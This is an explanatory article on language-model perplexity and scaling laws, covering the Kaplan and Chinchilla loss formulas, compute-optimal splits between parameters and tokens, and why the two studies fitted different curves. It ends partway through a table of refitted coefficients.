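# Does language-model perplexity scale predictably, and how does the choice of test text change the trend?

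## What is perplexity, and what would predictable scaling mean?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The lower its perplexity on a document, the more probability it gave to what actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a closely related quantity, the loss, falls along smooth curves as developers make models larger and train them on more text. Researchers call the formulas for such curves scaling laws. Developers use them for planning because they can typically train a very large model only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out, and so have to settle its size and training data beforehand.

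### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

Language models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens using a fixed list called the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their text, which they collected from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, came to 16.2 billion words, 22.9 billion tokens and 96 gigabytes. That is about 1.4 tokens per word and a little over four bytes per token (an unaccented English letter takes up one byte).

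Given a run of tokens, the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the next token. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that one pass over a document yields a prediction at every position, each based only on the tokens before it. Researchers can therefore score a document without having the model write anything.

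The predictions depend on the model's parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a training text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives the actual text a higher probability. D is the number of tokens processed in pretraining, counting repeats. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built at the AI laboratory DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

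A base model has been pretrained to continue text but has had no further training. Developers then train it to follow instructions, reason and act, in a stage called post-training. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives the model knowledge, and post-training lets the model access it. The scaling laws for loss concern base models.

A model can score well on a text because it trained on it, so researchers measure loss on test text that they keep out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens of their web text for this and also tested on books and Wikipedia. Test texts have varied widely since then. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents from web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, Wikipedia and computer code. OpenAI scored 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to *Interpreting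 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used the loss on the training text itself. This is valid when no text repeats, because the model is scored on each passage before training on it, but it estimates the loss only on text of the same kind as the training text.

### Loss and perplexity

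The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)]

perplexity = e^loss

Each p is the probability of that token given all the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. They add up to 4.85, so the loss is 1.21 and the perplexity is 3.36. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 3.36 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. One that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257.

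Because of the logarithm, a confident mistake raises perplexity sharply. If the third token had received a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity of the whole text would have been 11.2. The logarithm also means that a fall of 0.1 in the loss cuts perplexity by about 10 percent, whatever the starting point. Researchers often use the two names interchangeably, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls perplexity and cross-entropy loss equivalent. Both measures rank models in the same order on the same text, but a curve that is simple in one is not simple in the other. The scaling laws describe the loss, which some charts label log-perplexity.

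Both numbers are averages over many tokens, most of them ordinary. Frequent strings can dominate the average and hide differences on rarer ones. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of language-model fit, tries to offset this with a separate measure for each vocabulary entry. The loss also doesn't measure whether a model can complete a task.

### Compression and bits per byte

The loss can also be read as a file size. With logarithms to base 2, the losses on the four tokens in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, 7 in total, and a compression program that uses the model can store the text in close to that many bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method, called arithmetic coding. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's slice, divides that among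 the possible second tokens, and repeats this for each later token. After four tokens, the remaining slice is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 1/128 wide. Identifying a slice of that width takes about seven binary digits, plus at most about two bits of overhead for the whole text, however long it is. Anyone with those digits and the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

Good predictors are therefore good compressors. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested this on a megabyte of news articles from 2026, using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose weights had been public for about a year before the articles appeared. The standard program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model needed 0.80 and the 14-billion-parameter model 0.60. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which can exceed the size of the text. Delétang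 and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its size with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the total was 14 times the original size once they counted the parameters. This omission doesn't matter for measuring how well a finished model predicts new text.

Greene's unit, bits per byte, is the loss on a text converted to bits and divided by the text's length in bytes:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

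If the four tokens in the example cover 16 bytes, the result is 7/16, or 0.44 bits per byte. Suppose another tokenizer cuts the same 16 bytes into eight tokens, and a model using it also needs 7 bits in total. Its loss is lower, at 0.61, and so is its perplexity, at 1.83, although it predicts the text no better. Its bits per byte are still 0.44. Researchers therefore prefer bits per byte for comparing models with different tokenizers, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that even this unit is not fully neutral.

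### Training compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The training program then runs a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth-observation data, splits this pass into two calculations, each as large as the forward pass. One finds how the loss responds to a layer's inputs, and the other finds how it responds to the layer's parameters. Together they add 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token.

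For GPT-3 the rule gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same rule but counts only the parameters that are active on each token. The rule ignores the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones in its context. Kaplan and colleagues drop this term because it is small when the model's internal width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length. The approximation is usable but not exact. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the figure at 5.76 × 10²³.

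Loss depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training text, as well as on the total. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues used it to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. A curve of loss against compute therefore depends on an assumption about this division, usually that it is the best one.

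### Power laws and the loss floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Write X for parameters, training tokens or compute. The simplest scaling law is then

L = A × X^(−α)

where L is the loss, A is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms gives log L = log A − α log X, so on a chart with logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −α. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplied its loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

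The line cannot stay straight for ever. Text is partly unpredictable: many different words could end most sentences, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over them. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero, although they saw no sign of this in their largest runs. Later formulas include a loss floor, E, for the part that no amount of scale removes:

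L = E + A × X^(−α)

Only the excess over the floor, L − E, now follows a power law. On logarithmic axes, the excess is a straight line, while the loss is a curve that flattens. The invented example below shows the size of this effect when the floor is 1.5 and each tenfold increase in scale halves the excess. The last column extends a straight line, on logarithmic axes, through the first two losses.

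| Scale (X) | Excess over floor | Loss | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 1.63 | 0.91 |

By the fourth row the straight line has passed below the floor, to a loss that no model could reach.

Real fits are sensitive to the same choice. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six models from the openly released Pythia family with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and the fit's mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. Subtracting the floor, E, before fitting a straight line does not solve the problem, because this requires a very accurate value of E, which researchers usually don't have until they have fitted the whole curve. Hoffmann and colleagues write that the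 floor, which nobody observes directly, should correspond to the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. How well a fitted E estimates that entropy depends on how well the formula holds far beyond the runs used to fit it.

The power law also fails when there is very little training data, because the model can do no better than a crude guess and adding a little more data barely changes the loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) therefore treats the power law as describing only the range between this plateau and the floor.

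### Three meanings of "predictable"

A claim that loss scales predictably can mean three different things, and the later questions test each in turn.

Predictable scaling can mean that the curve fits the runs used to compute it. This is a weak test, because the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has five adjustable numbers, which are set to keep the errors on those runs small. A formula of the wrong shape can also pass, as the straight line in the table does by fitting its first two points perfectly.

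A stronger claim is that the curve predicts the results of larger runs that weren't used to fit it. A developer needs such a prediction before committing money to a large run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters, and used the results to choose the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. How far a forecast reaches beyond its data matters as much as whether it held. In the table, the straight line misses by 0.21 one step beyond its data and by 0.47 two steps beyond.

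The most demanding claim is that the coefficients (the floor, the constant and the exponent) stay the same when the training data, the training method or the test text changes. One laboratory's curve could be used to predict the perplexity of another's models only if this were true. Kaplan and colleagues did not claim this, and wrote that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that new data or a new training procedure can change both the floor and the slope. Even if the coefficients do change, a curve may still forecast well for a developer who keeps the data, the method and the test text fixed from one run to the next.

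In Greene's measurements, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.60 bits per byte on the news articles and 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*, the novel that James Joyce wrote in a largely invented language. Going from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one lowered the score by 0.20 bits per byte on the news and 0.24 on the novel. These drops are a quarter of the smaller model's score on the news but only a ninth of its score on the novel. Greene tested three model sizes, too few to tell whether the two texts differ in their floors, their exponents or both.

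## Which formula links loss to parameters and training tokens?

Kaplan and colleagues published one formula in January 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published another in March 2022. Most later work on this question starts from one of the two. Both teams used their results to work out how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan's team recommended spending most extra compute on a larger model, but Hoffmann's team recommended increasing the model and the training text in equal proportion.

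### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training datasets held 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages, and the main test text was a held-out part of the same collection. The parameter count, N, excludes the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each vocabulary entry and each position in the context. When embeddings were counted, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. When they were excluded, models of different depths fell on a single line. At a fixed N, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

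The team varied one quantity at a time. To isolate model size, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. A standard run had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or almost six passes through the text. To isolate data, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and stopped each run when its test loss no longer improved. To isolate compute, they looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size reached with a given number of operations. Each experiment produced a power law without a floor:

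L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

Each formula holds only when nothing else limits the model. For example, the formula for N assumes plenty of data, and the one for C assumes the best model size for the compute budget. D here counts the distinct tokens in the dataset, not the tokens processed, because the runs repeat their text. Increasing parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 16 percent, compared with 20 percent for data and 11 percent for compute.

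In practice both parameters and data are limited, so Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The formula reduces to a power law in N when D is unlimited, because the second term in the brackets disappears, and to a power law in D when N is unlimited. For 1.5 billion parameters, it gives a loss of 2.25 with unlimited data and 2.31 with 23 billion tokens, so the shortage of text raises the loss by about 0.06. The fit was good except on the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens. The formula also implies that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting (learning the training text too closely to predict new text well).

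The evidence for this formula is its fit to the data. It was chosen partly because of an argument, which the paper calls speculative, that overfitting should shrink in proportion to 1/D. The paper also acknowledges having no solid theoretical explanation for any of its laws.

The advice on compute came from another formula, which Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the course of training:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

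S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of compute C gives a best model size that grows as C^0.71, compared with C^0.73 in the actual runs. The number of tokens processed then grows only as C^0.27, mostly through larger batches, because the number of steps grows as C^0.03. An efficient run stops when its loss is about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. By the paper's calculation, such a run reaches the same loss as a smaller model trained to within 2 percent of its own eventual loss, using 65 percent less compute and a model 2.7 times as large.

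These laws contradict one another at large scale. Because efficient training adds data so slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. They wrote that the laws must break down at or before this point, and suggested that the loss there might approximate the entropy of natural language. The crossing was far beyond any run in their 2020 study, but DeepMind's Gopher, described in a 2021 paper, used about two-thirds of that compute.

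### The formula of 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million, so the range was closer to what developers were building. The training text came from MassiveText, a DeepMind collection, and was sampled as 45 percent web pages, 30 percent books, 10 percent news, 10 percent C4 (a public web dataset), 4 percent computer code and 1 percent Wikipedia. The fits use the smoothed training loss on this mixture. The parameter count N includes the embeddings.

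The team trained each model size for several different lengths, with a separate learning-rate schedule for each length. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually lower it during a run. When the schedule was more than 25 percent longer than the run, the model finished with a clearly higher loss. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run scheduled to end at that point.

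Hoffmann's formula has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token.

A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor, and the approximation improves as N grows.

B/D^β is the loss added by limited training. The model is trained on only a sample of all possible text, with a limited number of parameter updates, so its loss is higher than that of the best possible model of its size.

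With the published coefficients, the formula is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Halving the parameter term takes 7.7 times more parameters, and halving the data term takes 12 times more tokens. Adding more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other indefinitely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls a model capacity-limited when it has too few parameters for its data, since more text mostly repeats what the model cannot fully represent. It calls a model data-limited when it has too little text, because the additional parameters are undertrained.

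Theory supports the form of the formula but not its fitted exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss mathematically into an ideal part, an approximation part and a training part, then assumed a power law for each of the last two. Both fitted exponents are well below 0.5, which is the value that results for simple two-layer networks suggest for parameters and the fastest rate that theory allows for this kind of training.

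The team found the five coefficients by minimising the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. Their error measure gave less weight to outliers, which made the fit follow the larger runs more closely than the smaller ones. They started the search from a grid of 4,500 points to avoid settling on a poor solution.

The formula simplifies by leaving out any term that combines N and D, so it predicts that going from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the effects of N and D are not fully separable and that the formula fits poorly at extreme values of N and D. The Farseer formula, from *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), lets the benefit of data depend on model size.

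### Three ways to estimate the best balance

A run is compute-optimal if no other split of the same compute between N and D would give a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimal split in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first analyzes the training curves of models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each trained for four lengths that spanned a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it identifies the run with the lowest loss and records that run's model size and the number of tokens processed so far. It then fits power laws to show how these two quantities grow with compute.

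In another method, the team fixed the compute in advance. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of different sizes on each, giving smaller models more tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. For each budget, the final losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, because small models lack capacity and large ones see too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that this approximation introduces systematic biases when the curve is asymmetric or the tested sizes are not centred on its lowest point.

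The remaining method fits the three-term formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculates the best balance from it.

The table compares the resulting exponents with the 2020 result and gives the recommended number of training tokens under each fit for two model sizes. The token counts in the last row follow from the constants Kaplan and colleagues published.

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Tokens for 10 billion parameters | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
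|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 205 billion | 21 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 220 billion | 27 trillion |
| Three-term formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 410 billion | 94 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 43 billion | 0.23 trillion |

The three methods of 2022 give similar exponents, but their recommended token counts diverge as model size increases. At a trillion parameters, the three-term formula gives more than four times as many tokens as the method based on training curves. All the recommendations for that size are extrapolated far beyond the models used in the fits. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at higher compute budgets than a power law would predict, so their straight-line fits may overestimate the best size for very large runs.

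The balance between parameters and tokens did not depend much on the training text. When the team repeated the fixed-budget method on C4, both exponents were 0.50. On GitHub code, they were 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens.

### Deriving the best balance from the formula

The three-term formula gives the compute-optimal N and D directly. For a fixed amount of compute, C = 6ND, so D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

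L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the parameter term falls and the data term grows, because a larger model can process fewer tokens for the same compute. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

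In a compute-optimal run, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 percent more tokens. The ratio between the penalties for limited parameters and limited data is therefore the same at every compute budget. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, limited parameters account for 45 percent of the removable loss and limited data for 55 percent.

Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

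D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published coefficients, G is 1.34, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. (The exponents in the table, 0.46 and 0.54, come from coefficients with more decimal places.) If α and β were equal, parameters and tokens would grow at the same rate. Because β is smaller, the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the parameter penalty, so tokens must grow slightly faster than parameters as compute increases.

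Putting the best N and D back into the formula gives the lowest loss for each budget:

L = 1.69 + 1,070 / C^0.1535

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor, as long as the developer keeps parameters and training tokens in the right balance.

### An example with 70 billion parameters

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

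L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times more parameters and ten times more tokens, which takes 100 times the compute, the loss is

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The next table adds Gopher, which had almost the same compute budget as Chinchilla, and two runs that increase only parameters or only tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Floor as share of loss | Perplexity |
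|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 85% | 7.34 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 87% | 6.94 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 | 89% | 6.63 |
| Ten times the tokens | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 | 91% | 6.42 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 93% | 6.13 |

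In every row, most of the loss is the floor, E, which scale cannot remove. Using a hundred times Chinchilla's compute lowers the total loss by only 6 percent, but it halves the part that scale can remove, from 0.247 to 0.124. Whether that is a small or a large improvement depends on E, which is itself estimated from the fit. If the true floor were lower, the same two losses would leave much more room for progress.

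The balance between parameters and training tokens matters. In the table, Gopher's parameter term is lower than Chinchilla's, but its data term is so much higher that its loss is higher overall. According to the formula, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could not reach a loss below 1.85, even with unlimited parameters.

For Chinchilla's compute, the formula with its published coefficients gives the lowest loss at about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. The predicted loss of that run is 1.930, against 1.937 for Chinchilla. Near the optimum, halving the model and doubling the text changes the loss by less than 0.01, so small errors in the coefficients can change the optimal size a lot. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 explains most of the difference between 32 billion parameters and the 40 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues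 reported for Gopher's budget. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the data and finds an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The 2020 compute law has no floor, so it predicts that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11 percent. The 2022 formula predicts a drop of 3.7 percent for the next tenfold increase beyond Chinchilla and 2.7 percent for the one after that. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* plots the two curves together and shows that they behave similarly over a certain range and then separate. The levels of the curves are not strictly comparable, because the two studies used different text and tokenizers, but the difference in shape remains.

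### Conflicting advice on extra compute

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommend a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many training tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommend increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. For a hundredfold increase, the 2020 recommendation is 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens, and the 2022 recommendation is ten times as many of each.

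Many developers had followed the 2020 advice. Jurassic, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21 Labs, trained on 300 billion tokens, as did GPT-3 and Gopher. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues, using their training-curve method, recommend 3.7 trillion tokens for a model the size of GPT-3, 12 times what GPT-3 received.

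For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 formulas gave a best model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this disagreement by training a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher tests the same point at nearly 600 times the compute. Chinchilla predicted the text better on every part of the Pile, a public collection of varied texts, and its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher.

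The large comparison is less controlled than the small one. Chinchilla saw more text than Gopher, so according to the paper, it was more likely to have trained on parts of the test material. It also used an improved training algorithm, which lowered the loss in separate experiments on smaller models. Some of its advantage over Gopher may therefore come from something other than the balance of parameters and tokens.

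A poor balance between parameters and tokens can waste much of the compute while raising loss only slightly. With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, following the 2020 advice would mean training about 2 trillion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.83 for that run, only 0.02 higher than if parameters and tokens each increased tenfold. But equal scaling would reach 1.83 with about 40 times Chinchilla's compute, so the unbalanced run wastes 60 percent of its budget. This calculation assumes that the 2022 formula holds well beyond the scale of the data used to fit it.

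The two teams' results conflict partly because they measured differently. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the 2020 study's fixed learning-rate schedule, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) cites that study's exclusion of embeddings from N.

The 2022 advice is now best known as a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by the model designs it listed. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Li and colleagues, using their own models and formula, instead found that the best ratio rises steadily with compute.

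*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The rule does not include the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. A developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests, though the loss will be slightly higher than the same training compute could achieve.

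## Why have careful studies fitted different curves?

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. Two papers from June 2024 trace most of this gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and trained its smaller models. Differences in training text seem to have mattered little. Studies can also fit different curves to the same training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula to Hoffmann's results and found a higher loss floor, which leaves less to gain from scaling.

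### Embedding parameters and small models

Many models use their embedding table twice. At the input, the model looks up the row for each token, which takes almost no arithmetic. In the last layer, it multiplies its internal state by the whole table to score every possible next token, which takes as much arithmetic as any other layer with the same number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their parameter count, N, and also left this last step out of their compute estimate, C.

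For a large model the omission hardly matters, because the table grows in proportion to the model's width while the rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, fits a simple relationship to the model designs in the Chinchilla paper:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

N here excludes embeddings. By this formula, embeddings make up 83 percent of all parameters in a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters, half at 10 million, 5 percent at 1 billion and 0.3 percent at 70 billion. Many of the models in the 2020 study were small, so leaving out embeddings distorted the low end of its size range far more than the high end. As models grow, the count without embeddings rises faster than the full count, which makes the best model size appear to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

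Pearce and Song estimated the size of this effect by simulation. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate training curves for 20 models of the sizes in the 2020 study, removed the embeddings from N and C, and fitted a power law to the most efficient runs. The exponent was 0.74 with the 2022 coefficients and 0.78 with the refitted ones, whereas the same formulas give 0.46 and 0.51 when N includes the embeddings. At these sizes, the count without embeddings does not follow a power law, so the fitted exponent is only a local approximation, and it falls towards 0.5 for larger models.

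They checked this by training five very small models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74.

### Last-layer cost, warmup and optimizer settings

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the same question using more than 900 training runs. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two web datasets, one of them similar to Kaplan's. They started with Kaplan's batch size, learning-rate schedule and counting method, then made one correction at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change.

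| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's counting and training settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last-layer cost included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, no learning-rate decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's direct fit gave 0.88. The published 0.73 came from a later adjustment for batch size.

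Leaving the last layer out of the compute estimate made it too low by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Including the layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small compute budgets, the best run would have ended before warmup did or soon afterwards. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was efficient, which raised the apparent best number of tokens for those budgets. As a result, the best number of tokens appeared to grow more slowly with compute, and the best model size more quickly. When Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size fell by another 0.10.

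Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay instead. Kaplan's schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at this scale never lasted more than 10 billion, so the rate had hardly fallen when they ended. Matching the decay to each run reduced the loss but moved the exponent by only 0.03. Pearce and Song also found little effect in their small experiments, where the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 when they changed the schedule. Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of the best rate for each, raised the exponent to 0.58.

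The remaining change was to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens gave small models only a few hundred updates in an efficient run. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and β₂, which controls how long the optimizer averages over past updates, separately for each model size. This lowered the exponent by 0.08 to 0.11 compared with the corrected-warmup runs. Across compute budgets, the best number of tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb ranged from 8 to 1,536 under Kaplan's settings, but only from 14 to 16 with the tuned settings.

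How much each correction changes the exponent depends partly on the order in which the corrections are made. When the team kept the tuned settings but restored Kaplan's counting and warmup, the exponent was 0.72, almost exactly Kaplan's published 0.73. Apparently, Kaplan's batch-size adjustment had already fixed most of the optimizer problem, and counting and warmup account for the gap between the two published exponents.

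Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of that gap to counting alone. Their simulation includes models with fewer than a thousand parameters, where embeddings make up most of the parameters, while Porian's smallest model has 5 million. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. Both papers conclude that the problems come from small models. In a large model, the last layer uses a negligible share of the compute and a fixed warmup is a small part of the run.

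Porian's evidence also has limits. The runs used about as much compute as the 2020 study and much less than the 2022 one. The team tuned the optimizer only on its smaller models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the result towards a best ratio near 20. They thought this was unlikely, and the settings they tuned on RefinedWeb gave a similar exponent on the other dataset.

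### A new fit to the Chinchilla data

Besiroglu and colleagues took their data from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper. The plot was a vector graphic, so the file stored each point's exact position and colour. They read model size and training compute from the position and loss from the colour. The colour scale had 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5, which limited the precision to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and excluded five that had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. They then fitted the 2022 paper's formula, using its error measure and grid of starting points.

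| Coefficient | Published in 2022 | Before rounding | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
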